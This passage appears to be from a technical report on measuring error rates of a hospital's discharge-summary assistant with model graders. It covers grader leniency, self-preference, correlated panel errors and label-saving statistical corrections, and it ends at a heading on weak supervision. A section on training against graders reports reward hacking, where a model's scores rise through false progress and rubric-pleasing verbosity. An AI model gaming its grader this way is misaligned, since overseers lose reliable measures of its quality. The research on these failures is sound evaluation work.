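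The patient's record also doesn't contain current medical rules. If the assistant and the grader both learned an outdated dose limit, the grader will pass a draft that follows it. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes graders that look up missing facts, such as current prescribing information, before they decide. The survey compared five graders that gather evidence or check their work in several steps, and found uneven gains. But the comparison used tests of general preference, which may not reward looking things up.

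### Leniency and self-preference

Model graders tend to be too lenient. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared five graders with the majority vote of three leading models on medical and scientific answers. All five wrongly passed more criteria than they wrongly failed. On the medical answers, GPT-5 wrongly passed 4.4% of criteria and wrongly failed 3.0%, while the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly passed 37.1% and wrongly failed 1.0%. Because the graders were judged against other models, the comparison would miss any leniency they all shared.

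Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted about 53,000 wrongly passed criteria by cause. In 36%, the answer supplied only some of the several things the criterion required. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted something that was only related to what the criterion required. The invented rubric makes the first mistake more likely because one criterion requires both a list of changed medicines and the reasons for the changes. A draft that listed the changes without reasons might well pass, so the doctors should split the criterion in two.

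Model graders also favour their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this on criteria that a program could check, such as whether code ran correctly. When an answer failed a criterion, some graders were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written the answer themselves. On HealthBench, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. GDPval's grader, an OpenAI model, agreed less well with experts about work from OpenAI's stronger models.

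Hiding which model wrote each answer hardly helps. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that the bias was about 8% smaller when the graders were told the models' names. Graders apparently respond to an answer's style or content, which hiding the name doesn't change. The hospital can reduce the bias by choosing a grader from a different developer than the assistant's.

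That precaution may not be enough when the hospital compares the assistant with its own doctors. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts and a Qwen model compared literature reviews written by people and by AI. The experts ranked the human reviews first for overall usefulness. Qwen's judgments gave them an Elo score (a rating based on wins and losses) of 310, compared with 2,490 for GPT-5.2's reviews. On the usual Elo scale, a gap that large means the human review would almost never win. Qwen and GPT-5.2 come from different developers, so the grader seems biased toward AI writing in general. People should therefore judge any comparison between AI and doctors.

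### Why a panel of graders adds little

Having several models vote can be barely more accurate than using the best one alone. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models classified the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither, and Kohli scored them against the majority answer of 100 people. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. If the models had been just as accurate individually but their errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time.

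The models' mistakes coincided. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation between two graders' mistakes. With nine graders and a correlation of 0.391, the panel has 9/4.13, or 2.2 effective votes. Two such graders would have 1.4 effective votes and five would have about 2.0, and adding more similar models could not raise the number above 2.6. The same calculation for human annotators gave 5.8 effective votes.

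These were general language questions and slightly older models, so the correlation for discharge summaries may be higher or lower. The hospital can measure it from the drafts its doctors have labelled. Until it does, it shouldn't treat a unanimous panel as proof, because Kohli's nine models were still wrong 9% of the time when they all agreed.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes don't solve this. Kohli tried weighting the graders by accuracy and using Dawid and Skene's method, but neither closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting. Complex methods also need more expert labels. Seven graders that each answer yes or no can produce 128 patterns of votes, so 200 labelled drafts would supply fewer than two examples of each on average. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) compared learning a separate correction for every pattern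 with simpler methods such as averaging. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 tests.

### Training a system against its grader

A grader's errors become more damaging when a developer uses its scores to train the system. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

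Training a system against a model grader raises its score, but the gain can come from better answers or from answers that fit the grader's biases. If the grader favours long answers, the system learns to write long answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and measured the share that three stronger models all rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65%, so by the end most of the apparent progress was false. On HealthBench, the model improved until step 200 but had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training score kept rising. With a stronger grader, the share of false progress stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score improved until the end of training.

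A stronger grader can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. Even in that run, strong models preferred the trained version when they used the rubric but preferred the original when they judged overall quality without it. The trained version was more complete but less accurate and less concise. Most of the criteria rewarded an answer for including something, and few penalised it for what it added. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes a rubric harder to exploit by removing a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, but this doesn't help with faults that no criterion mentions.

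The hospital doesn't train its assistant, but it could create the same pressure by rewriting the assistant's instructions until the grader's score improves. Automatic revision carries a similar risk. In one of Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak's experiments, a model revised its answers using feedback from a grader that couldn't see the instructions the answers had to follow. The share of instructions the model followed fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers simply told the model to revise, the share rose to 87%. The hospital therefore needs some doctor-labelled drafts that nobody uses for tuning.

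### Whether the grader is now the better judge

All these tests assume that the experts' verdicts are correct, which can be disputed. Leading models now match or beat professionals on many tests. In Zhao and colleagues' study, each of the ten models correctly answered at least 311 of 319 questions about medical guidelines. A grader can read a patient's whole record for every draft, at any hour, while the hospital pays its doctors for ten minutes. The doctors in the paediatric emergency trial missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. If a grader flags such an error in a draft that a hurried doctor has passed, the grader may well be right.

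If so, agreement with doctors understates the grader's accuracy. Suppose the doctor judges 95% of drafts correctly and the grader 99%, and their mistakes are independent. They would agree on 94.1% of drafts, so the grader would appear to be wrong on 5.9%, about six times its true error rate. Even a perfect grader would agree with the doctor on only 95% of drafts.

The argument is strongest for labels that experts produce quickly and for facts that anyone could check with enough patience, and weaker for judgement. GDPval's experts spent over an hour on each comparison and agreed with each other more than the grader agreed with them. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the grader agreed with physicians most on calculations and least on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient. Physicians also agreed least with each other on that question, so we can't tell from the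 low agreement whether the grader or the physicians were wrong.

A panel that judged the disputed cases without knowing which verdict came from the model would provide better evidence. Published attempts fall short of this. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 proofs on which its model graders and a human disagreed, without showing it either verdict. GPT-5.5 agreed with the model graders about 45% of the time, but as another model it may share their mistakes. Many of the disagreements also arose because people could award 4 or 5 points out of 7 and the model graders could not.

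*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had computer scientists settle disputes about whether a text contained invented information. They had no background in the subjects of the texts, and they saw the models' answers before choosing a final label. The closest result to an expert panel preferring the model's judgment comes from *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), in which five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. The model grader chose the same report as the majority in eight pairs. It agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, but with only ten pairs the difference could be chance.

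The label needed to settle a dispute between the grader and a doctor depends on what they disagree about. If the grader flags that the ward stopped a patient's tablets and the doctor saw no sign of this, the hospital can check the drug chart without asking for another opinion. An outcome label, such as a biopsy result, may settle a disputed diagnosis. If the dispute is about whether an omission could change the patient's care, the hospital needs specialists with the full record and plenty of time. They see both verdicts without being told the source of either, and cite the passage that decides the case.

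Such a panel is affordable because it reads only a few drafts. If the grader and the doctors disagreed on 20 of the 200 drafts in the test, three specialists could each spend half an hour per draft for a total of $5,400. They should also read 20 drafts on which the grader and the doctors agreed, mixed in with the others, to look for mistakes that both made. That would double the cost to $10,800. If the panel mostly sided with the grader, the hospital could try replacing the second doctor with the grader, which would save up to $54,750 a round.

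## Measuring an error rate with fewer expert labels

A grader can agree with the doctors' final verdict on 97% of drafts and still badly distort the hospital's estimate of its error rate. If the true rate is 5%, the grader's figure could be anywhere from 2% to 8%, depending on whether its mistakes are missed errors or false alarms. The hospital can correct the figure by having doctors read some of the drafts the grader scored. This takes fewer expert labels than using doctors alone, but it usually saves much less than the low price of grading suggests.

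### Correcting the grader's average

Prediction-powered inference averages many cheap ratings and uses a few expert labels to remove the bias in that average. Suppose the grader marks 7% of a quarter's 13,800 drafts as wrong. Doctors read another 200 graded drafts and reject 9 (4.5%), while the grader had flagged 13 (6.5%). The grader's rate was two percentage points too high on that sample, so the hospital subtracts that difference from 7% and reports 5%.

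Let H be 1 if the experts find a draft wrong and 0 if they don't, and let G be the grader's verdict on the same scale. The grader alone scores N drafts, and both the grader and the experts score n others.

estimate = (average of G over N drafts) + (average of H − G over n drafts)

If both sets are random samples of the same drafts, the estimate is right on average, however biased the grader is, because the second term measures that bias. Its variance is

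variance = Var(G)/N + Var(H − G)/n

Grading costs pennies, so the hospital can make N large and the first term small. The second term is small when the grader usually agrees with the experts, because H − G is zero wherever they agree. If they disagree 3% of the time, the variance of H − G is at most 0.03, compared with 0.0475 for the expert labels alone. For a margin of error of one percentage point, the hospital would still need about 1,150 expert labels, down from 1,825, even if grading were free and unlimited.

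With a poor grader, the gap can vary more than the labels do, and the hospital would do better to ignore the grader. A weighted version deals with this by giving the cheap ratings a weight λ according to their usefulness:

estimate = (average of H over n) + λ × (average of G over N − average of G over n)

This estimate starts from the experts' error rate and adjusts it if their sample contains unusually many or few flagged drafts. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. The best value is λ = Cov(H, G) / [(1 + n/N) Var(G)], where Cov measures how much the two verdicts vary together. With that value, the variance is never higher than with experts alone, although in practice the hospital has to estimate λ from its labels. If the 3% disagreement is half missed errors and half false alarms, λ is about 0.68 and the hospital needs about 970 labels.

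Both versions estimate the rate that the experts would report if they read every draft. They don't correct the experts' own mistakes.

### Why a grader rarely halves the number of labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out the most that any such correction can save. Their measure is the sample efficiency factor, which is how many times more expert labels the hospital would need for the same precision without the grader. If ρ is the correlation between the grader's scores and the experts', then

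best sample efficiency factor = 1/(1 − ρ²)

No unbiased method can do better than this when verdicts are yes-or-no and the expert labels are chosen at random. More grading doesn't help, because it makes the estimate of the grader's average more precise, but not the estimate of the gap between the grader and the experts. A tenfold reduction in expert labels would require a ρ² of 0.9.

According to the main theorem, if a grader is no more accurate than the system it grades (it agrees with the experts no more often than the system is right), then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the factor can't exceed 2.

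For example, the hospital's assistant is wrong on 5% of drafts, so a grader that is no more accurate is also wrong on at least 5%. Among graders wrong on exactly 5%, the most useful one catches every error, so all its mistakes are false alarms. It flags 10% of drafts, and half of those flags are wrong, so a flagged draft is as likely to be good as bad. For an error rate e, this grader's ρ² is (1 − 2e)/(2(1 − e)). That is 0.47 at 5%, and it rises toward 0.5 as errors become rarer but never reaches it. A grader that also misses errors has a lower ρ².

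The table applies the formula to six possible graders, with a 5% error rate and a margin of one point.

| Agreement with experts | Errors caught | Good drafts flagged | Best factor | Expert labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 1,825 |
| 95% | 50% | 2.6% | 1.3 | 1,420 |
| 95% | 100% | 5.3% | 1.9 | 960 |
| 97% | 40% | 0% | 1.6 | 1,120 |
| 97% | 70% | 1.6% | 1.9 | 970 |
| 97% | 100% | 3.2% | 2.5 | 720 |

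The first grader passes every draft, so it catches no errors, yet it agrees with the experts 95% of the time. A vendor's agreement figure is therefore a very poor guide to how many labels a grader will save. The hospital should ask what share of errors the grader catches and what share of good drafts it flags.

The limit is lower still if the grader tends to make the same mistakes as the assistant. Dorner and colleagues show that, in a task with two possible answers, the factor is at most 1.125 if the grader makes every mistake the assistant makes and some of its own. This is another reason to choose a grader from a different developer.

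They tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, by marking models' answers against another model's instead of the official key. The best possible factor stayed below 2, often well below, except when the leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts chose the better of two chatbots' replies, the factor with GPT-4 as the grader came close to 2 for some of the six chatbots but never reached it. The models are old, but the theorem holds for any grader and system that meet its conditions.

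A grader that is more accurate than the system can exceed the limit of 2. If it makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, the limit becomes 2/ε, which is 3.3 for a grader that is wrong on 3% of the hospital's drafts. A grader can be more accurate than the system when checking is easier than doing the task, when there is enough data to train a specialised grader, or when the system is a weaker model chosen to save money. In a discharge summary, this advantage is more plausible for detecting invented facts than for detecting omissions.

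Because difficulty varies, a grader that is weaker overall may be stronger on some kinds of case, which offers another way around the limit. The MMLU results suggest this is uncommon. Even when Claude, the stronger model, graded GPT-4, the factor exceeded 2 in only 6 of the 57 subjects. When GPT-4 graded Claude, the factor stayed below 2 in every subject.

### How often to ask the expert

The theorem leaves out the cost of grading. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived the cheapest mix of the two kinds of rating. Suppose the grader scores T drafts and the hospital sends each one to the experts with probability π. If a grader's rating costs c_g and an expert label c_h, then

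cost = T × (c_g + c_h π)

variance = (Var − MSE + MSE/π) / T

Var is the variance of the expert labels. MSE is the mean squared difference between the grader and the experts, which for yes-or-no verdicts is simply the share of drafts on which they disagree. A lower π saves money on each draft but increases the variance, so the hospital has to grade more drafts. Multiplying the two formulas cancels T, and the product is smallest when

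π = √[(c_g/c_h) × MSE/(Var − MSE)]

The hospital pays $60 for an expert label and, say, 12 cents for a grader's rating, so c_g/c_h is 0.002. With a 5% error rate Var is 0.0475, and with 3% disagreement MSE is 0.03. The rule gives π = √(0.002 × 0.03/(0.0475 − 0.03)), so the hospital should send about 5.9% of the graded drafts to doctors. For a margin of error of one percentage point, it has to grade about 20,400 drafts and send about 1,190 of them to doctors. The doctors cost about $71,500 and the grader about $2,400, for a total of about $74,000 and 400 hours of doctors' time. Using doctors alone would cost $109,500 and take 608 hours.

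At 4,600 discharges a month, the hospital would need more than four months to accumulate 20,400 drafts. It could instead use the 13,800 drafts from one quarter, in which case it would need about 1,210 labels and pay about $74,400.

The result is much more sensitive to the grader's accuracy:

| Disagreement with experts | Share sent to experts | Drafts graded | Expert labels | Cost of the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
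| 1% | 2.3% | 18,100 | 420 | $27,000 |
| 2% | 3.8% | 21,200 | 810 | $51,000 |
| 3% | 5.9% | 20,400 | 1,190 | $74,000 |
| 4% | 10.3% | 15,200 | 1,570 | $96,000 |
| 5% | 100% | none | 1,825 | $109,500 |

At 5% disagreement, MSE is larger than Var, and the rule sends every draft to the experts. The rule treats a grader that catches half the errors the same as one that passes every draft, because both disagree with the experts on 5% of drafts. The weighted version distinguishes between them, and with the first grader it would still need only about 1,420 labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues also apply a weight after collecting the labels. At 3% disagreement, knowing the best weight in advance would reduce the hospital's cost further, to about $64,000, if the grader's mistakes were half misses and half false alarms.

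A disagreement rate of 3% is optimistic for whole summaries, because the two clinicians in the Dutch study disagreed on 11.6%. A grader might reach 3% if the hospital counted only clear factual errors and adjudicated the doctors' verdicts, but the hospital would have to check this.

Checking also takes labels. When Angelopoulos and colleagues had no similar data to draw on, they had all of the first 200 cases labelled and used them to estimate the quantities in the rule. Those labels also count towards the final estimate. But with 3% disagreement, 200 drafts would contain about six disagreements, and the true rate could be anywhere from 1.1% to 6.4%. The hospital wouldn't know whether to send the doctors one draft in 40 or all of them, so it should update its estimate of the rate as labels come in.

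### Asking more often about doubtful drafts

A grader is usually more reliable on some drafts than on others. For example, there is less to get wrong in a draft about a two-day stay for a routine operation than in one about six weeks in intensive care. The active version of the rule therefore sends each draft to the experts with a probability proportional to √u, where u is the expected squared gap between the grader's and the expert's judgments of that draft. It always sends the drafts with the largest u.

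Suppose four-fifths of the drafts are easy, and the grader disagrees with the doctors on 1% of the easy drafts and 11% of the hard ones. The average disagreement rate is still 3%. Under the active rule, the doctors label 3.4% of the easy drafts and 11.2% of the hard ones. That takes about 860 labels and costs about $53,000, which is $21,000 less than asking the doctors at a fixed rate.

To keep the estimate unbiased, the hospital has to divide each correction by the chance that a doctor would read that draft. The correction for an easy draft with a 3.4% chance is therefore multiplied by about 30. If the grader often misgrades drafts that it scores with high confidence, a few of these heavily weighted corrections can change the estimate substantially.

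The confidence scores therefore need calibration, which means adjusting them so that about one in ten drafts with a score of 10% is wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues did this by fitting a curve to labelled cases. Calibrating a panel of graders takes more labels. Zhu and colleagues point out that an organisation needs some labels to choose the graders, others to fit the way of combining them and still others to test the result. In one of their simulations, the correct answer depended on the exact pattern of six graders' votes, and the error of the most flexible method fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once the labels covered all the patterns. A hospital with 200 labels is unlikely to have enough to cover them all.

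The active rule's most striking result on real data comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1, using settings learned from comparisons of other models. The active rule needed about 40% of the usual budget to reach a typical error of five percentage points. However, the majority verdict of ten runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash stood in for the expert, and the cheap grader was a small model trained to imitate it. An error of five points is also about ten times what the hospital can accept.

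A more relevant test used human judgments of whether a system's answers were correct and supported by a cited document, along with cheap ratings from a language model. Both rules beat human labelling alone, but the active rule was barely better than requesting human labels at a fixed rate, because the language model's confidence varied little and did not predict its mistakes well.

Stratified sampling is a simpler way to use the same idea. The hospital sorts the drafts into groups, samples each group separately and weights the results by group size. It can use the grader's verdicts to divide the drafts into flagged and unflagged groups. If the grader catches 70% of errors and flags 1.6% of good drafts, 70% of flagged drafts are wrong, compared with only 1.6% of unflagged drafts. Correctness varies far more among flagged drafts, so they should get about 16% of the labels although they make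 up 5% of the total.

With a quarter's drafts, this would take about 820 labels and cost about $51,000. The hospital needs only a rough idea of the grader's accuracy to divide up the labels, and a poor division makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Stratifying would help somewhat even with the grader that the fixed rule discards, which catches half the errors and disagrees with the doctors on 5% of drafts. With that grader, the hospital would need about 1,200 labels if grading were free. The saving exceeds Dorner and colleagues' limit for random samples because the doctors no longer read a random sample.

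### Estimating hits and false alarms

Another group of methods estimates how often the grader catches an error (its hit rate) and how often it flags a good draft (its false-alarm rate). The hospital can then correct the grader's count with the same measured-rate formula it would use for imperfect doctors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contrasts this with prediction-powered inference, which corrects the grader's average error without modelling missed errors and false alarms.

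*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in both rates. This margin can be wide, because the correction magnifies any error in the estimates. With the grader whose rates are 70% and 1.6%, the hospital would need about 2,070 randomly chosen labels to get a one-point margin, more than it would need without a grader. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven graders Lee and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, gave a more precise result than estimating directly from the same number of human labels. GPT-4.1-mini did give a more precise result on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

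The advantage of this approach is that its calibration can stay valid when the error rate changes. Suppose the hospital calibrates that grader when 5% of drafts are wrong, and finds as many misses as false alarms. Later the error rate doubles to 10%, and the grader flags 8.4% of drafts. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels would report 8.4%, because it assumes that the average gap between the grader's labels and the experts' is still zero. The other method correctly reports 10% without new labels, because the grader's hit and false-alarm rates haven't changed.

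Reusing calibration labels after the system changes works only if the grader still makes the same kinds of mistake at the same rates, which is doubtful. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the grader and one set of calibration labels for both models, the corrected result put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points, because Mistral Large was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Weighted prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 15 points.

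Checking the grader doesn't always reveal a problem. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the grader showed no clear difference in how well it judged them. Yet when both models shared the same calibration, Gemma's estimated accuracy was 9 points lower than the other model's, with an interval that excluded zero. This is another reason for the hospital to recheck its grader whenever the vendor replaces the assistant's model.

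*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) aims to get a better estimate of the error rate from a small sample by estimating it together with the grader's hit rate and false-alarm rate. The method uses the expert labels to set a plausible range for each of the grader's two rates and rules out solutions outside those ranges. On tests with toxic comments and unsafe answers, it cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Grouping cases by the grader's confidence cut the error by up to about 30%, roughly what 40% more labels would achieve. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

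The drawback is a small bias, which doesn't shrink as the grader scores more drafts if the ranges are wrong. As with doctors' labels, false alarms matter most. By Shen and colleagues' formula, at a 5% error rate, misjudging the false-alarm rate by one percentage point distorts the result 19 times as much as misjudging the hit rate by the same amount.

### Rare errors, small samples and drift

None of these methods can find errors that the grader never flags and the doctors never read. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for AI agents that handle transactions. The grader reported no defects in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. For such a batch, the hit-rate formula gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the grader's hit rate, and prediction-powered inference would rely on the expert labels alone.

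The hospital would face this problem with life-threatening errors. If doctors read 1,190 unflagged drafts and found no such error, then by the rule of three, up to one in 400 unflagged drafts could still contain one. Having doctors read every draft that the grader flags as dangerous is a good way to find errors, but it won't show how many the grader misses.

Small calibration samples can produce corrected rates that are impossible or too imprecise to report. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether AI systems recommended items that weren't in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the estimate of the grader's specificity was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. With 48 labels per group, *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) got an interval that included zero and concluded that it couldn't report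 a precise corrected figure.

The drawback of a small sample is clearest when an organisation has to prove that a system is safe enough. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit. The test is designed to pass an unsafe system no more than, say, 5% of the time. Suppose the hospital wants to show that fewer than 8% of drafts are wrong, and has 20,000 drafts graded by the grader that flags 70% of wrong drafts and 1.6% of correct ones. If the hospital knew those two rates exactly, the assistant would pass as long as the grader flagged fewer than 6.8% of drafts. If it had estimated them from 200 labels, the threshold would drop to 4.7%. The grader flags 5%, so the assistant would fail for lack of labels, even though its true error rate is well below 8%.

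The way the hospital picks and labels the sample matters as much as its size. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume the choice of cases doesn't depend on earlier results. If doctors read whichever drafts look suspicious, the hospital doesn't know each draft's chance of selection and can't correct for it. The doctors also shouldn't see the grader's verdict when they label a draft. The form in the catalogue study displayed it, and the researchers acknowledge that this pulled people's labels towards the grader's. That makes the grader look more accurate than it is, so the correction is too small.

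Calibration cases also have to resemble the cases the hospital wants to measure. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviews of a scientific paper raised similar points. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 87.1% of similar points and 96.8% of different ones, and the researchers used those rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. None of the 164 pairs compared two human reviewers, so the correction assumes that the same rates apply to those comparisons, which the researchers call plausible but untested. The hospital would make a similar assumption if it calibrated the grader on surgical wards and then used it in paediatrics.

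Fresh labels in every round are the safest protection against drift. At $74,000 a round, quarterly monitoring would cost $296,000 a year instead of $438,000. Between rounds, the grader can still provide a warning at little cost. If it normally flags 5% of drafts but flags 8.4% one month, either the assistant has become worse or the grader has changed. The hospital can't tell which from the flags alone, but it has good reason to hold the next round early.

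## Training with rules, cheap labels and partial labels

The hospital may also want a program that checks every draft for a particular mistake, such as a missing change in medicines, before a doctor signs it. A small model trained for that one job is cheap to run, but training it can take thousands of labelled drafts, and 5,000 labels at $60 each would cost $300,000. Labels for training don't have to be as accurate as labels for measuring, because a model can learn the right pattern even when some labels are wrong, as long as the mistakes don't follow a pattern. An organisation can therefore replace many of its experts' verdicts with cheaper labels from rules or less qualified people, or with partial answers.

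### How weak supervision works

Weak supervision starts with an expert's rules. The expert, or a programmer working with one, turns each rule into a labelling function, a small program that outputs a label for a case or abstains. A majority vote or a statistical "label model" combines the outputs for each case into one weak label. The developer then trains the final model on the weak labels.

Suppose a consumer group wants a model that finds unfair terms in online contracts, and a lawyer writes three rules:

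- Rule A votes "unfair" if a sentence contains "sole discretion" or "without notice".
- Rule B votes "unfair" if it contains "suspend" or "terminate" together with "for any reason".
- Rule C votes "fair" if it contains "we will notify you" or "you may cancel".

| Sentence | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We may suspend your account for any reason and without notice. | Unfair | Unfair | Abstains | Unfair |
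| We may change prices at our sole discretion, but we will notify you first. | Unfair | Abstains | Fair | Tie |
| You may cancel your subscription in the settings. | Abstains | Abstains | Fair | Fair |
| You agree to bring any claim in the courts of Nevada. | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains | No label |

A label model can break the tie by giving more weight to reliable rules. Suppose Rule A fires four times as often on unfair sentences as on fair ones, Rule B fires three times as often on unfair ones, and Rule C fires twice as often on fair ones. If the rules make their mistakes independently and half of all sentences are unfair, the odds that the price sentence is unfair are 4 × ½, or 2 to 1 (a probability of 67%). For the sentence about suspending accounts, the odds are 4 × 3, or 12 to 1 (92%). These probabilities depend heavily on how common unfair terms are, and fall to 18% and 57% if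 only one sentence in ten is unfair.

The label model has to estimate how reliable each rule is without knowing the right answers. It does this from how often the rules agree, much as Dawid and Skene's method does for experts. Take three rules that vote on every sentence, are equally accurate on fair and unfair ones, and make their mistakes independently. Let e be twice a rule's accuracy minus 1, and let c be twice the rate at which two rules agree minus 1. Then c₁₂ = e₁e₂, and the same holds for the other pairs, so

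e₁ = √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃)

If rules 1 and 2 agree on 74% of sentences, rules 1 and 3 on 66%, and rules 2 and 3 on 62%, then e₁ is √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24), or 0.8, and rule 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for rule 2 and 70% for rule 3. These estimates are wrong when two rules make the same mistakes, because the calculation treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

None of the lawyer's rules covers the sentence about Nevada. Such gaps are the main reason to train a final model instead of just running the rules. A language model trained on thousands of weakly labelled sentences may learn what unfair terms have in common and flag that sentence too. It may also miss it, and only a lawyer's label would show whether the model was right.

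Weak supervision can check existing labels as well as produce new ones. *SALUS* (2026) applies it to tests in which a model turns questions into database queries, where having experts review every reference answer would cost too much. Its labelling functions test the query's results, its structure and whether it matches the question. A label model combines their votes into a probability that the reference answer is correct.

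### Whether rules beat a few dozen expert labels

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Weaker Than You Think* that researchers had greatly overestimated the value of weak supervision. Most methods trained models on weak labels, but their developers also used clean labels, meaning correct ones, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Some datasets supplied thousands of these clean labels. When Zhu and colleagues took them away on eight English-language datasets, the trained models did no better than the raw weak labels. A model trained directly on the clean labels beat the weak-supervision methods almost every time.

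For most of the datasets, training on ten or so clean labels per class was enough to do better than training on the weak labels. The researchers also tried training on the weak labels first and then on the clean ones. This helped a great deal when there were five clean labels per class, raising accuracy from 63% to 84% on a task that sorts questions into six types. With 50 clean labels per class, accuracy on the same task was 93% without the weak labels and 94% with them, and the gain was under 1% on six of the eight datasets.

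Clean labels were most useful where they contradicted the weak ones. Performance dropped substantially when more than 70% of the clean labels matched the weak labels, so a lawyer who only confirms the labels produced by the rules adds little.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the datasets were too easy. Most had a few classes of similar size and needed no specialist knowledge, and some of the rules were poor. Their own benchmark, BoxWRENCH, has harder tasks and more careful rules. For increasing numbers of clean labels, they train one model on the clean labels alone and another on weak labels followed by the same clean labels. They compare methods by the crossover point, which is the number of clean labels at which the first model performs as well as the second. A low crossover point means that the rules saved few clean labels.

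On four of six older datasets, the crossover came before 200 clean labels. It came after 1,000 on Banking77, which sorts bank customers' questions by purpose, and Amazon31, which sorts product reviews by category. On the legal task, Claude9, the 200 available labels were too few to reach it. The table shows results with majority voting.

| Task | Measure | Clean labels | Weak and clean labels | Clean labels only |
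|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 (77 classes) | Accuracy | 250 | 75.2% | 57.1% |
| Banking77 | Accuracy | 1,000 | 86.5% | 84.9% |
| Amazon31 (31 classes) | Accuracy | about 1,450 | 74.3% | 73.6% |
| Amazon31 | Accuracy | 5,805 | 79.2% | 79.0% |
| Claude9 (9 classes) | Macro-F1 | 50 | 0.345 | 0.165 |
| Claude9 | Macro-F1 | 200 | 0.582 | 0.347 |

The two papers' findings differ less than their titles suggest. Zhang and colleagues give the number of labels in the earlier finding as 50, but it was 50 per class, which would be 3,850 for Banking77. With 1,000 labels, or only 13 for each of the 77 classes, the model without rules was 1.6 points behind the one with rules. That is close to what Zhu and colleagues found. On Amazon31, the rules still helped after 1,000 labels, but by less than a point.

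The legal result is the strongest evidence for rules. Claude9 consists of sentences from the terms of service of 50 online platforms, labelled by annotators for eight types of term that may be unfair under EU consumer law. A law graduate student wrote the rules using 24 labelled examples. More than 90% of the sentences belong to a single class, so accuracy was about 91% with or without the rules. But with all 200 labels, macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight, was about 0.58 with the rules and 0.35 without them. These scores come from the paper's tables, although its text gives the gap as 5%.

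A model trained on 50 clean labels with the rules scored about as well as one trained on 200 without them, so the rules replaced roughly 150 labels. If a lawyer on $141 an hour spent five minutes on each sentence, those labels would cost about $1,760. At that rate, the rules would be cheaper only if they took less than 12.5 hours to write. The crossover point doesn't include that time. As Zhu and colleagues point out, writing rules also takes someone who knows the field and can turn that knowledge into a program, and such people are scarcer than labellers.

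The quality of the rules mattered more than the method of combining them. On a task about how chemicals affect proteins, Zhang and colleagues consulted a neuroscience doctoral student and revised an older set of rules. Some of the faults were simple, such as a search for "not" that could also match "notable". The revision raised the crossover point from about 800 labels to 1,600. Majority voting did about as well as the best label models, and one label model, FlyingSquid, made the legal rules almost useless.

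Both studies trained small language models from around 2019. Larger models usually need fewer examples, so the crossover points would probably be lower today. Neither study found a way to test a model without clean labels. If the consumer group tested its model against the three rules, a model that copied them would get a perfect score, and the sentence about Nevada would not count.

### Rules for scans

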